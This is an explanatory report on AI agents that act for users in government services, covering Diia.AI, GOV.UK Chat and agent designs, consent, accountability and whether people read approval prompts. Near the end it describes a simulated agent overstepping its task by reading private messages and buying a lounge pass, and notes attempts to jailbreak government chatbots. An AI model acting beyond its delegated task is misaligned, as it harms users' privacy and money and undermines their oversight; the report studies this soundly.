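# AI agents acting for users in public services, education and creative software: autonomy, consent and accountability

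## What it means for an AI agent to act for someone

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person, plans steps towards it and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a government database. Agents now order certificates from governments, fill in benefit applications, work through online courses and edit designs. The user is the person the agent acts for. The developer is the company that builds the agent or the model it runs on, and the deployer is the organisation that offers it to users, such as a ministry, university or software company. One firm can be both developer and deployer. Delegation is the user's grant of authority to do a task, within any limits the user sets. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) similarly describes a person who sets the goal and the boundaries but does not direct each step.

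People have long had relatives, accountants and charity workers handle their paperwork, and courts and lawmakers have had time to settle who may sign and who is liable for a mistake. They have had much less time to settle those questions for software that acts on someone's behalf.

### One change of address, from request to result

Moving house is a good test case because it is tedious and involves many offices. The UK government's August 2025 press release *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* uses it as an example, suggesting that an agent could update the address on a digital driving licence, register the user with a new GP and register them to vote in the right constituency.

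GOV.UK Chat, an experimental chatbot in the UK government's app, answers questions using guidance from the government's website. Its help page, *About GOV.UK Chat*, advises users to double-check the answers. Someone who types "I've moved house" into a chatbot like this can learn which offices to notify, but then fills in the forms themselves. A wrong answer doesn't itself change any record, and the user has a fair chance of noticing the error before submitting the forms.

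An agent also deals with the forms. AI Studio, a team that designs and tests AI services for GOV.UK, has been trying out such an agent, and its designers' posts describe the steps fairly fully. Kowalczyk's *Actions, skills and modes* describes a loop in which the agent thinks, plans, acts and reflects, adapting as it goes.

An agent acting for someone starts from that person's request, and the wording affects what it does. In *Using agentic AI to curate tasks for users*, Kowalczyk writes that the team gave the agent a map of government services and told it to choose among them based on what it took the user's current goals to be. A user who mentions their driving licence could get help with that first and offers of related tasks afterwards. A user who has moved and isn't sure what to do might instead get their address updated across government, then a list of what remains, such as council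 tax and the electoral register.

The agent makes a plan from the user's request. *How might AI agents make work visible?*, by Downs, describes designs in which the user can open each task to see what it requires, what its consequences are and why the agent included it, and can then question or cancel it. In Downs's companion post, *How might AI agents create space for planning before action?*, this stage is private, and the conversation stays on the user's device until the user decides to act.

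The agent looks up information, and later changes it, by making tool calls. A tool call instructs ordinary software to do one thing, such as fetch a record or send a new address. *Principles for using conversational and deterministic UI* (Newton-Dunn) calls this kind of software deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result. The language model chooses the function and fills in the values. The agent can use only the functions its designers provide, which limits the damage it can do. However, the model can still enter the wrong flat number, and the software can then save it without an error.

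Before the first call that changes a record, the agent should stop at a confirmation step and wait for the user's approval. Downs shows this step as a screen that lists the information to be sent to GOV.UK, with a toggle that the user swipes to start the plan. The agent then makes the calls, reads the responses and either continues or returns with a question (the licensing office may have an old surname on file, for instance). Meanwhile, the user can follow a board that shows which tasks are in progress, waiting or done.

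All this comes from sketches and test runs, and Kowalczyk notes that some of the services involved are not yet in place across government. Still, users of an agent no longer fill in every form themselves, as they would with a chatbot, so their control depends on where the designers make the agent stop.

### User autonomy and agent independence

User autonomy is the user's ability to make, understand and change the choices that matter to them. Agent independence is how much an agent does without asking. Much of the literature calls both "autonomy", which is confusing because a person's autonomy can rise or fall as the agent becomes more independent.

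An AI agent can increase a person's autonomy. Dealing with government takes effort, and some people never get as far as the choice they are entitled to make. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) matches a standard list of these burdens with things agents can do. An agent can put complex rules into plain language, check a person's data against the entitlement rules, or keep watch for entitlements the person has never heard of. If someone moves house without knowing that they must register again to vote, an agent that tells them unprompted gives them a real choice. Continuous monitoring is the most useful of these services, but it also requires the agent to act most independently.

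Suppose the same agent has a different user, who is staying with her sister for three months while builders repair her flat. She only wants her licence to show where she can receive post. The agent takes "I've moved" literally, so it updates her address everywhere, changes her doctor and moves her voter registration. It does each step competently, but she has lost the choice of which offices should treat her as having moved.

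An agent can also narrow a user's choices before it acts, through the options it suggests. In one pattern in Kowalczyk's tests, a person asks about council housing but might do better to apply for housing benefit. Suggesting the alternative helps if the agent has guessed the person's situation correctly, but otherwise it steers someone who may not know enough to object.

Making the agent ask more often only partly solves the problem. In another of the team's examples, a user whose father has died faces eleven tasks. If the agent asked for confirmation of each one in the week of the funeral, the user would probably approve them all without reading. It seems better to ask for the user's attention where a mistake would do harm. AI Studio is exploring something like this, which Kowalczyk calls a "careful compliance mode", with extra verification and more friction for matters such as planning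 a retirement.

### Consent, oversight and accountability

Consent is the user's informed, specific and revocable agreement to an action or a use of data. A user who swipes to start the moving-house plan is well informed, because the screen shows what they are about to share. Their consent is less specific, because one swipe starts the whole plan even if they never opened the individual tasks. *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?*, from Propel, a US company that makes an app for people on benefits, proposes a sensible minimum for revocation, which is that users can withdraw an agent's access at any time and that doing so should not obstruct their ability to manage their own case. Withdrawal prevents further actions but does not undo those the agent has already taken.

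Oversight is a person's ability to approve, watch, stop or reverse what an agent does. Before an action, it requires a preview and a confirmation step; during the action, a view of progress and a working way to cancel; and afterwards, a record of what the agent did and a way to undo it. Undoing an action doesn't always undo its effects. If an agent changes a user's address by mistake, the user can restore the old one in a minute, but that won't bring back a bank card already posted to the wrong house.

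Overseeing an agent takes more than a "cancel" button. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of thirty experts who met in Valencia in March 2026. According to the paper, effective oversight needs the power to intervene, enough access to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for following up. Agents make each of these harder. A user who sees "address updated" has the right to object, but the agent had entered the wrong flat number several tool calls earlier, the log may belong to another company, and the whole process may have taken less time than it takes to read the message.

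Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain an action, correct it and bear its consequences. Liability is the part of that duty that a court or regulator can enforce, through rules such as the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. Several parties could be accountable for the wrong flat number. The user may have mistyped it, the developer's model may have garbled it, the deployer may have left out a check, or the office that holds the record may have accepted an address that does not exist. Finding out which requires reconstructing what happened, and this creates what Jenkins and colleagues call a paradox of traceability, because the log that shows how the agent got the address wrong also records where the user lives and used to live. They suggest layered audit trails and limits on who may open them, but add that balancing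 traceability against privacy requires value judgements as well as engineering.

### The roles that human helpers already have

Citizens have used helpers to deal with government offices for decades, and the rules for those helpers already cover some of these questions. Propel sorts the helpers in US benefit and tax programmes into three groups.

Assisters explain a programme, gather documents and prepare applications, but carry no legal liability of their own. They include outreach workers for SNAP, the main US food assistance programme, and volunteers who help with tax returns under the VITA scheme. Preparers, such as paid tax preparers, are responsible for what they submit. Propel also includes in this group the navigators and brokers who enrol people in health insurance. Representatives act fully in the applicant's place, like the authorised representative who applies for SNAP on a household's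 behalf.

The line between helping with a tax return and preparing one is thin. An older edition of the US Code of Federal Regulations excludes VITA volunteers from the definition of a preparer, and purely mechanical help does not bring a preparer's penalties either, according to Moskowitz LLP's *Who does the Internal Revenue Service consider a Tax Preparer?*. But under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a person who gives advice can count as a preparer without signing the return. By analogy, an agent that types what the user dictates resembles a typist, but one that decides which deductions to claim is doing a preparer's work, even if its terms of service call it something else.

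In SNAP, a household can be liable for its representative's mistakes, so Propel's description of representatives as absorbing the legal risk of acting for someone is at best half true. The current rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires the household to name its representative in writing, and the representative to be an adult who knows the household's circumstances. In most cases the state must also warn the household that it will be liable for any overpayment that results from the representative's errors. The CalFresh Guide's *Authorized representatives*, a plain-language guide to California's version of the programme, likewise states that the representative can do anything the household can and that the household pays for the mistakes. A separate provision in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also makes a representative who causes an overpayment responsible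 for repaying it, so the money can come from either.

In 2015 Intuit, the maker of the tax program TurboTax, tried using software to represent people applying for SNAP. It faxed in applications for its users and listed itself as their authorised representative. According to Propel, some of the applications states received contained only special characters and symbols, and Intuit shut the system down by 30 January. Officials could at least contact Intuit as the company responsible. An AI agent is not an adult and cannot incur liability under current US law, so Propel proposes that agents start as assisters.

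### Who supplies the agent

Who provides or chooses an agent can greatly affect the user's position, even when two agents carry out the same change of address in the same way. The state provides some agents, such as Ukraine's Diia.AI, which orders government services through a chat. Users choose others themselves, such as a general assistant like ChatGPT or an agentic browser, a web browser with a built-in agent that can click, type and submit on sites where the user is logged in. A third group comes with software that someone else chose. A university may switch on an agent inside its learning platform, the software it uses to deliver courses, assignments and marks, such as Canvas, and a design company may add one to a program its customers already pay for.

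Ownership is central to the framework for "citizen agents" in *We need “semantic” alignment on AI government agents*, an essay by Parazzoli and Monge (August 2026). By ownership they mean whether the government deploys the agent or citizens bring their own. A government that deploys its own agent is accountable for it and can choose the supplier, test the system and write the contract. When citizens bring their own agents, the government can do none of these things, and it cannot see the user's instructions or tell whether the user really intended what the agent submitted. Parazzoli and Monge see a possible middle way, in which people use their own tools but prove who they are through the government's identity system, and governments admit only certified agents.

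Parazzoli and Monge, whose essay also appeared on Apolitical as *We need semantic alignment on AI government agents*, call their second dimension autonomy, which this report calls agent independence. They split it into initiative (who starts) and discretion (how far the agent goes before it checks back). The split is useful because an agent can have much of one and little of the other. In Portugal, registering a birth at the maternity hospital triggers an eligibility check for family allowance, and the family then gets a text message with a proposed amount to accept. Estonia has run something similar since 2019. In both countries the state starts the process but the parent still has to agree, so there is a lot of initiative and very little discretion. An agent that noticed a house move and re-registered the person without asking or telling them would have both. Parazzoli and Monge ask what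 such an agent can commit the citizen to, and who is liable if it files something wrong.

The third dimension, specialisation, runs from an expert in one domain, such as tax or permits, to a general orchestrator that routes each request to the right office. A house move calls for an orchestrator because people who have just moved don't think in terms of departments. Deciding where to keep the knowledge about each service is harder. Three hundred agencies could each build and maintain an agent, which Apolitical's version of the essay calls costly and likely to fail, or each could publish a description of its services that any competent model can read. Each agency would then be responsible for errors in its own description.

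The framework suits a ministry deciding what to build or buy, but it is less useful for understanding the user's position. Consent comes up mainly in a footnote, where the two writers observe that a state which takes the initiative must continuously assess its citizens. "By or onto government" also does not cover an agent that a university installs. The student did not choose that agent, and the university probably did not build it, so a complaint may have to go through the university to a company with which the student has no contract.

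### Where agents fit among the other things called AI

Governments have used automated systems for decades, and a large literature examines who is accountable for them. How much of it applies to agents depends on the kind of system each study examined. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, June 2026) sorts systems into five classes. It separates two systems only where the technical difference between them changes something that matters for public values, such as whether a citizen can contest a decision.

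An address service could contain all five kinds of system. A rule that rejects an impossible postcode is a hand-coded system, because a programmer wrote the logic. A simple statistical model that flags suspicious changes of address is a glass-box system, because it learned its rules from data but an expert can still read them. A deep neural network that does the same job is a black-box system, because nobody can usefully read it. A chatbot built on a large language model is a general-purpose system. An outside company has usually trained it, so the office that uses it cannot fully inspect or control it. An agentic system is usually a general-purpose system with tools that let it pursue a goal over many steps and change things in the world.

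That last step changes when a person can usefully check the system. An official can read a chatbot's reply before relying on it, but an agent carries out a course of action and has already changed the records by the time there is a finished output to review. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that oversight has to happen while the system runs, and that findings about chatbots whose every output a human can review do not apply to agents.

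They then checked how well 91 highly cited papers on AI in government, published from 2019 to 2025, make such distinctions. Fifty of the papers (55%) do not make clear what kind of system they studied. In addition, 31% motivate their work with one kind of system and study another, and 41% draw conclusions broader than their evidence supports. These figures are probably too low, because a second reader could remove a criticism but not add one. None of the 91 papers studied an agentic system, partly because agents of this kind only began to emerge in 2023 and a sample chosen by citations favours older work. The most cited research on AI in government therefore offers no direct evidence about software that files a form for someone.

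## Ukraine's Diia.AI: an agent run by the state

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation launched Diia.AI to the public on 1 September 2025. The agent is part of Diia, the state's platform for online services, which people use through a web portal or a phone app. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, called it the world's first state-run agent that provides services in a chat as well as answering questions (Kyrychenko, 2025, *New Diia.AI tool brings artificial intelligence help to Ukraine's e-government portal*). At first it provided only one service, an income certificate, and gave advice on everything else.

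Government chatbots were giving advice before Diia.AI. Estonia's Bürokratt, a network of chatbots on public bodies' websites, mostly answers questions. According to razomua.media's *The State Learned to Listen*, the ministry sees Diia.AI as different because it delivers the service in the chat, without sending the user to another page. Abu Dhabi's TAMM is more like Diia.AI than Bürokratt is, because it puts an AI assistant in the app where residents already order and pay for public services.

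At the launch, Fedorov promised five more services in the near future, according to *AI assistant launched on Diia portal*, but they were slow to arrive. When the ministry added a voice mode to the portal on 15 July 2026, its announcement, *Just say your request* (2026), still listed only one document that users could order, the same income certificate. The portal assistant can also look up business, property, land, pension and insurance records, according to *Diia.AI Now Supports Voice Conversations* by Kitsoft, the company that built the assistant's technical base.

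The new services went to the phone app instead. Since 14 May 2026, its users have been able to order a residence certificate for themselves or a child and pay traffic fines, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026). The ministry advertised something much broader. In a statement quoted in Komersant Ukrainian's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation has explained how to obtain certificates*, it described a user writing "I need to get a subsidy" and the AI handling all the paperwork, although none of these three services covers subsidies.

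### One request, step by step

Suppose a woman needs to show a bank what she earns. She opens Diia.AI on the portal, logs in and types her request, as UNN's *AI assistant launched on Diia portal in Ukraine* explains. The login is ordinary fixed code that identifies her by the same means as the rest of the portal, such as an electronic signature, so the model never has to work out whose income to look up. She doesn't need to type in her passport number or bank details, because the agent takes what it needs from state registers.

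Her message passes through two more pieces of software before it reaches the model. Fedorov describes one, a filter that blocks harmful or suspicious requests, in an op-ed, *Diia.AI*. The other is a gateway meant to keep her personal data from the model. Oleksandr Borniakov, the acting minister in May 2026, said in dev.ua's *People just sat there and attacked us* that the gateway encodes the personal data, passes the message on and decodes the reply. He also said that a very large part of the portal's traffic came from people trying to break the bot, and that the ministry had to install extra protection.

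The model is first used at this step. It is Google's Gemini (version 2.0 Flash at the launch), running on Google's cloud, and it identifies what she wants and which service fits. She can write "income certificate" or "something for the bank about my salary" and should get the same document. However, identical questions can get different answers, as Fedorov acknowledges. This hardly matters for a certificate, where the worst likely outcome is the wrong document or none, but it matters more for advice. Someone with a damaged home might ask how to claim compensation, and a poor answer could make them lose the claim, with no incorrect document to alert them to the mistake.

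Fixed code in Diia then generates the certificate from register data and sends it to her account and email address. Fedorov writes that register data stay out of the cloud model, so Gemini shouldn't receive the figure on her certificate. Probably no official sees it either. Ukrainian law calls this "automatic mode", in which software provides a service on request and the responsible body does no further processing. The definition appears in the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Порівняльна таблиця до проекту Закону України*, a table comparing the law on public services with a 2026 draft of amendments.

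Neither the ministry nor Kitsoft describes a confirmation step or signature between the request and the certificate. That seems reasonable here, because the certificate only copies information from a register without changing it, and the user can read it before giving it to the bank.

Traffic fines work differently because the agent starts the exchange, posting a notice of the fine in the chat with a payment link. The user still has to pay through the link, so the payment serves as confirmation. But the ministry's announcement doesn't mention a link for contesting the fine. A car owner whose brother was driving may have grounds to object, but paying is the quickest option in the chat.

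Confirmation steps will become more important if Diia.AI grows as Borniakov hopes. He wants people to be able to say "register my car" or "register my address" aloud. Those requests would change records, so a misheard flat number would cause the same trouble as a mistyped one does now. Voice in the app is due by the end of 2026.

### What reaches Google

The ministry gives slightly different accounts of what Gemini receives. *A global case study from Google* (2026), from the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, makes the stronger claim that the AI has no access to raw personal data and composes its replies only from anonymised information. Borniakov describes data that Diia encodes and later decodes. Data that someone can decode are not strictly anonymous, although Google may be unable to decode them. Both accounts could describe the same software if the case study uses "anonymised"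 loosely.

A larger gap is in what people type. Software can spot a tax number fairly reliably, but it will have more trouble with a sentence such as "my son lost a leg at the front, what can he claim?". That sentence contains no name or number, and the model can't answer without most of it. In *Ukrainian cyber resilience in focus* (2026), the ministry adds that the model does not store user data. That would limit the harm, but ordinary users can't check this.

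Another company, ElevenLabs, supplies the speech technology for voice mode. Users have to switch this mode on and grant access to the microphone, so they do consent to being heard. The ministry didn't explain in its announcement where the recorded speech goes. Users can also rate the system's answers, and the team uses the ratings to tune it. This is normal for a product in open beta, as Diia.AI was when the app version came out, but less usual for a source of official documents.

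### What the usage figures show

By March 2026, more than 200,000 people had used the portal assistant, and they had ordered and received over 6,000 certificates through it, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*. That is about 3 certificates for every 100 users.

The ratio had hardly changed since the first month. By 29 September 2025 the portal assistant had over 35,000 users and had produced over 1,000 certificates, also about 3 per 100 users, according to glavnoe.in.ua's *Diia.AI Becomes the World's First State AI Assistant* (2025). Subtracting these totals from the March ones leaves roughly 5,000 certificates for 165,000 new users, which is the same rate. Because later users did not order more, this suggests that curious visitors in the first weeks were not the main reason for the low figure.

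So ordering documents was a small part of what people did with the portal assistant. If some users ordered more than one, the share who got a certificate was even lower. Most people used Diia.AI as a chatbot for advice, where the model's answers are least constrained and no register supplies them.

The ratio counts everyone who used the assistant, including people who wanted to know how to sell a car and people who were trying to break it, so it is not a success rate. Most people don't need an income certificate in a given month. Calculating a success rate would require the number of people who asked for a certificate, the number who got one and the number whose certificate was correct. The ministry reports, however, that a quarter of all the income certificates people requested on the day of release came through the chat. The chat was therefore a popular route among people who wanted the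 document, at least on the day when it was in the news.

In May 2026, according to dev.ua, Borniakov said the portal assistant had issued more than 350,000 certificates from over 6 million requests. That would be nearly sixty times the March total. EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026) reports that the ministry's June update gave 2 million messages from more than 350,000 people. The certificate figure is probably the number of users, mislabelled. The 6 million requests are harder to explain, so the March and June figures seem safer to use.

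The app reached far more people. It had a million users about a week after its launch, according to razomua.media's *Million in a Week* (2026), and EconoTimes gives the ministry's figure of 3 million for the first month. These totals come without a count of documents or payments, so the app's ratio can't be compared with the portal's. The app's and portal's user counts may also measure different things, since the app's agent can contact a user about a fine before the user types anything.

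### Offers before anyone asks

The fine notices are an early part of what the ministry calls an "agentic state", which offers services before citizens request them. Danylo Tsvok, the ministry's chief AI officer, gave RBC-Ukraine an example in which the user still starts the conversation, by writing "I've had a baby". The agent then suggests the paperwork and offers to apply for a BabyBox, the state's package for newborns.

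The next stage drops that condition. Oksana Ferchuk, digital minister by August 2026, plans for the app to read basic facts from state registers, such as whether someone is a student or belongs to a group with special benefits, and suggest the programmes and payments that person is entitled to. The first such service is due by the end of 2026, according to InternetUA's *«Дія» почне сама пропонувати потрібні державні послуги для громадян* (2026). The team was still working out how to present the suggestions without irritating people.

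The case for this is strong. People miss out on benefits they have never heard of, and the state already holds the information that determines who qualifies. If it can write to a driver about a fine without being asked, it is hard to see why a new mother should have to search for the benefits she is entitled to.

The objection is that the state can't find the people who qualify without examining people who never asked it to. To offer a student grant, the system has to check who is a student. For other benefits, it has to check who is disabled, widowed or displaced by the war. This is profiling, the sorting of people by their data, even when the purpose is to help. The suggestion itself can also do harm. If a message about a disability payment appears on someone's phone at work, colleagues who see it learn something the owner may have kept from them.

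Ukrainian law already allows some of this, because its definition of an electronic public service includes services that an authority provides without an application. The ministry's 2026 draft would require the authority to tell the person about the event that triggered the service, or about the first step it had taken, and to get the person's consent to receive the service. This would protect people from an agent that re-registers their address without telling them. But the consent would come late, because a student could refuse the grant only after the state had looked at her record.

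The state could instead ask everyone once whether it may check their records for benefits they are missing. (The UK government plans agents that ask permission before acting.) But many of the people who don't claim benefits are likely to ignore the question too, so asking first will leave more money unclaimed. Checking without asking will include some people who would have refused. That seems the smaller harm when the result is a suggestion the user can dismiss, based on one or two plain facts, but it grows quickly if the system starts to combine registers or rely on guesses.

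Errors in a register are a separate problem. If a register doesn't show that someone is a student, the app makes no suggestion. That person may never learn that there was anything to claim and, unlike a rejected applicant, has no refusal to appeal against.

### Who corrects a wrong certificate

Diia.AI has a fairly clear chain of responsibility for an AI agent. Google supplies the model, Kitsoft built the assistant and the ministry deploys it. According to Diia's summary of the government's Regulation No. 1137, the ministry is the portal's holder, and a state enterprise, also named DIIA, is its technical administrator. The enterprise must protect the portal's data against distortion and unauthorised access. The ministry, as holder, is legally responsible for processing users' personal data in line with Ukraine's data protection act.

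The government amended the regulation to cover the use of AI on the portal and, in the same package, barred users from running bots and scripts there, according to UNN's *Identification from 14 years old and AI technologies*. A user who distrusts Diia.AI can fill in the ordinary forms, but can't send an agent of her own choosing. The ban also makes it harder for the ministry to blame someone else's software.

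These rules settle who runs the system, but they are much less helpful to the woman with the bank loan if her certificate shows half her salary. Neither Diia's summary of the regulation nor the ministry's comparison table names a body that must correct a wrong certificate or refund a fine paid by mistake. The law treats an electronic result as equal to a paper one, so the wrong figure is fully official. A general law on administrative procedure took effect in December 2023, and the 2026 draft would link appeals over public services to it. Authorities would have to give reasons for results that harm a person's rights or interests and explain how to appeal, though an appeal is better suited to a disputed decision and is a slow way to correct a typing error.

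No one is clearly accountable for a certificate that software issues automatically, either. The engineers who wrote the software never saw the salary, and the clerk who entered it years ago didn't see the resulting certificate.

Users have to do much of the work of correcting their data. Valeriia Koval, a deputy digital minister, said in September 2026 that people with old-style passports, or with register data that need correcting, have to take their original documents to a service centre. She added that the ministry was working to verify and fill in the registers, as InternetUA reported in *У Мінцифри пояснили, чому деякі українці можуть користуватися не всіма послугами Дії* (2026). The same issue came up on 2 December 2026 over a plan to replace some of the certificates required of large families with a marker in the state's data. Sokolenko (2026), in *«Соціальна ознака» замість довідок*,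 asked whether parents would now have to prove that the state had made the mistake. Koval's statement implies that a Diia.AI user with a wrong register entry would have to do so.

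## The UK's plans for agents that ask permission before acting

The UK government wants an agent that would do much more than order an income certificate, and its designers assume the agent will ask the user's permission first. In late 2025 the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs GOV.UK, wrote that it was exploring simple transactions in a chat, inspired by Ukraine's Diia.AI. A year later, its public tools answer questions, but none appears to submit anything for the user.

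### From the 2025 announcement to Liverpool

In August 2025 the UK government invited AI companies to lend specialists to help build a prototype agent over six to twelve months. The agent would start with jobs and training, then move on to other life events, and possibly reach the whole country from late 2027. Each stage would need a successful evaluation before the next began. The government would own the agent, and nobody would have to use it.

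The technology department chose Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, in January 2026. The company's first task was to build an assistant for job seekers. Anthropic called this an agentic system that would guide people through government processes and remember earlier conversations. It said users would control what the system remembered and could opt out at any time. "Guide" could mean telling a job seeker which form comes next or filling in the form for them.

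GDS was piloting the assistant by March. In a written answer to Parliament on 16 March (*Government Departments*, 2026), technology minister Ian Murray said that the pilot would finish soon and that an evaluation would follow. He gave no figures for user satisfaction, call centre volumes or accuracy, though the question covered all three. The government doesn't appear to have published the evaluation or released the agent since.

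The Government Digital Service (GDS) made GOV.UK Chat, the government's question-answering chatbot, available to GOV.UK app users without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. Between those dates, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The chatbot tells users not to share personal information and filters out any they do share, so it couldn't fill in a form about them even if it were given one.

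In June the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced another assistant for job seekers, which would have an online trial of about three months, according to The Independent's *Starmer to unveil artificial intelligence plan to help jobseekers find work* (2026). It is called the AI Work Assistant and belongs to the Department for Work and Pensions, according to The Executive Brief's *UK launches “AI Work Assistant” CV bot*. It helps with CVs, applications, job searches and career advice. The software can do all this without sending applications itself, though making them easier to write is enough to raise fears that employers will receive far more of them. It is unclear whether the assistant shares anything with the Anthropic pilot, which belongs to a different department.

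The most recent project is a 12-month partnership agreed on 20 November 2026. From January 2027, government engineers will work inside the Liverpool City Region's councils, building AI tools to help 16 to 24-year-olds into work or training. In *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026), the Cabinet Office promises that trained professionals will always make the decisions about a young person's support, and that data-sharing agreements and privacy assessments will be in place before anyone uses personal information. The tools may combine records from several services to show advisers who needs help. In that case the user is the adviser rather than the young person, and an agreement between two public bodies does not replace asking the young person for permission.

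In June 2026, Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee complained in *Rewiring the state* that the government had a vision of digital services but no detailed, measurable plan for delivering it. That seems fair in the case of the agent. The government has published a possible date for the national rollout, but it doesn't seem to have said how accurate the agent must be to qualify for it.

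### What the GOV.UK Chat pilots measured

The chatbot is much better documented. Software first sorts each question by type, so "Hi, how are you?" counts as a greeting and doesn't trigger a search for guidance. A Claude model then writes an answer based only on GOV.UK guidance and cites the pages it used. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the model gives what the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) calls a "partial" answer.

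GDS ran two public pilots of the chatbot. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in a test version of the app over four weeks. Users tried 508 times across the two pilots to trick the chatbot into a harmful or inappropriate reply, and GDS reports that its safeguards stopped every attempt.

Subject experts and automated tools judged GOV.UK Chat's answers. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90% in the latest. An answer counted as accurate only if it met every standard for published GOV.UK content, and many of the answers that failed addressed only part of the question. The chatbot answered only 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% figure covers only the questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope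 questions got an accurate answer.

The satisfaction figures are weaker. In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied with it. GDS lists 45 survey responses for the app pilot, so those percentages probably represent 33 and 29 people.

Responsibility for the chatbot is at least easy to trace. The Government Digital Service's official transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, lists the director of products and services as the senior responsible owner and Anthropic as an outside company that gave advice. Each of the chatbot's answers also links to its source.

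An agent would have less room for error. If it got each step of a task right 90% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would finish a seven-step house move without a mistake slightly less than half the time. The 90% figure describes answers, so an agent's accuracy on each step could be higher or lower, but the example shows why the government wants a person to approve what the agent does.

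### Rules borrowed from human helpers

AI Studio, the GOV.UK team behind the moving-house designs, began its work on permission by studying people who already act for others. Downs's *What human agency can teach us about designing agentic AI systems* describes how the team and an outside innovation studio interviewed carers, advisers, teachers, birth doulas and charity workers, and watched some of them at work. Downs reports that advisers at Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with problems such as debt and benefits, printed out plans and laid them on the table, where clients could point to a line and question it. At a Maggie's centre, which supports people with cancer, staff deliberately put off doing anything concrete until people had had time to talk.

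The team drew six rules for agents from this. People should be able to find an agent and recognise it as legitimate. The agent should turn a vague request into separate tasks that the user can inspect, and it should keep planning separate from acting. It should help people compare possible futures, such as retiring at 60 or 67. Several people should be able to use it together, because parents help children and carers help the people they look after. It should be clear about what it can't do and who will see the user's data.

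One of the team's sketches includes a task called "Transfer blue badge". A blue badge is a parking permit for disabled people. Suppose a man with Parkinson's disease moves in with his daughter, who handles his paperwork.

Downs, in *How might AI agents be found and identified?*, imagines people finding an agent by scanning a code on a letter, poster or even lamp post, perhaps with the Crown logo. Anyone could print a fake code with the same logo and paste it over the real one, so the logo can't be the only proof that the agent is real.

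The agent then lists the badge as a separate task, which father and daughter can discuss in the private planning space. They may decide to wait, because he might go home in the spring, and the agent tells the council nothing until one of them swipes to start. Downs writes that users should be able to stop, pause or change a plan at any point, though pausing won't restore a badge that the old council has already cancelled.

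The rule about shared use is the hardest to apply. Downs is right that an agent has to allow for shared use, since families do so much official paperwork together. But the rule doesn't settle whether her swipe counts as his consent to the badge application, or whether she may see his medical records. For consent, a British agent would need something like SNAP's rule that the household names its representative in writing. The agent should also tell them which of his details the council will receive, and that it can send the form but can't decide whether he qualifies.

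These rules are sensible, and starting from the habits of experienced helpers is better than guessing. But a good adviser can see when a client is nodding without understanding and go back over the page, while an agent that receives a swipe can't tell whether anyone read the screen.

### Whether people read what they approve

The largest set of data on this comes from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in early 2026 that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

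Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run a study of 1,053 paid professional testers doing coding work. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

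The testers also got worse as a session went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people who see prompt after prompt stop paying attention to them. Fatigue doesn't explain why testers let through more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment where a wiped folder would not have harmed them, and people probably take more care with their own files. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for that alone to explain. The evidence also comes from the company helping to build the government's agent, which is awkward for the UK's plans.

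Many users respond to constant prompts by turning them off. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the agent acted without a prompt. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so the user couldn't have made an informed choice.

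Some people who turn off the prompts seem to supervise the agent instead. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of another Anthropic study, reports that the use of automatic approval rises from about 20% among new users to over 40% among the most experienced. The rate at which users interrupt the agent also rises, from 5% to about 9%. Supervision suits a programmer who is already sitting in front of the agent, but it won't help someone who asks an agent to sort out her council tax and then goes to work.

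Programmers reading shell commands also don't represent the public well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry, who are closer to GOV.UK's users. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Every prompt described the action in plain language.

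One group had to approve or refuse every action, and it approved 40% of the ones that went too far. Nearly nine in ten people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only about a third let it read their bank transactions, and a similar share let it read their private messages. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a person can reasonably welcome a phone call they didn't ask for, but it is harder to say that about reading private messages.

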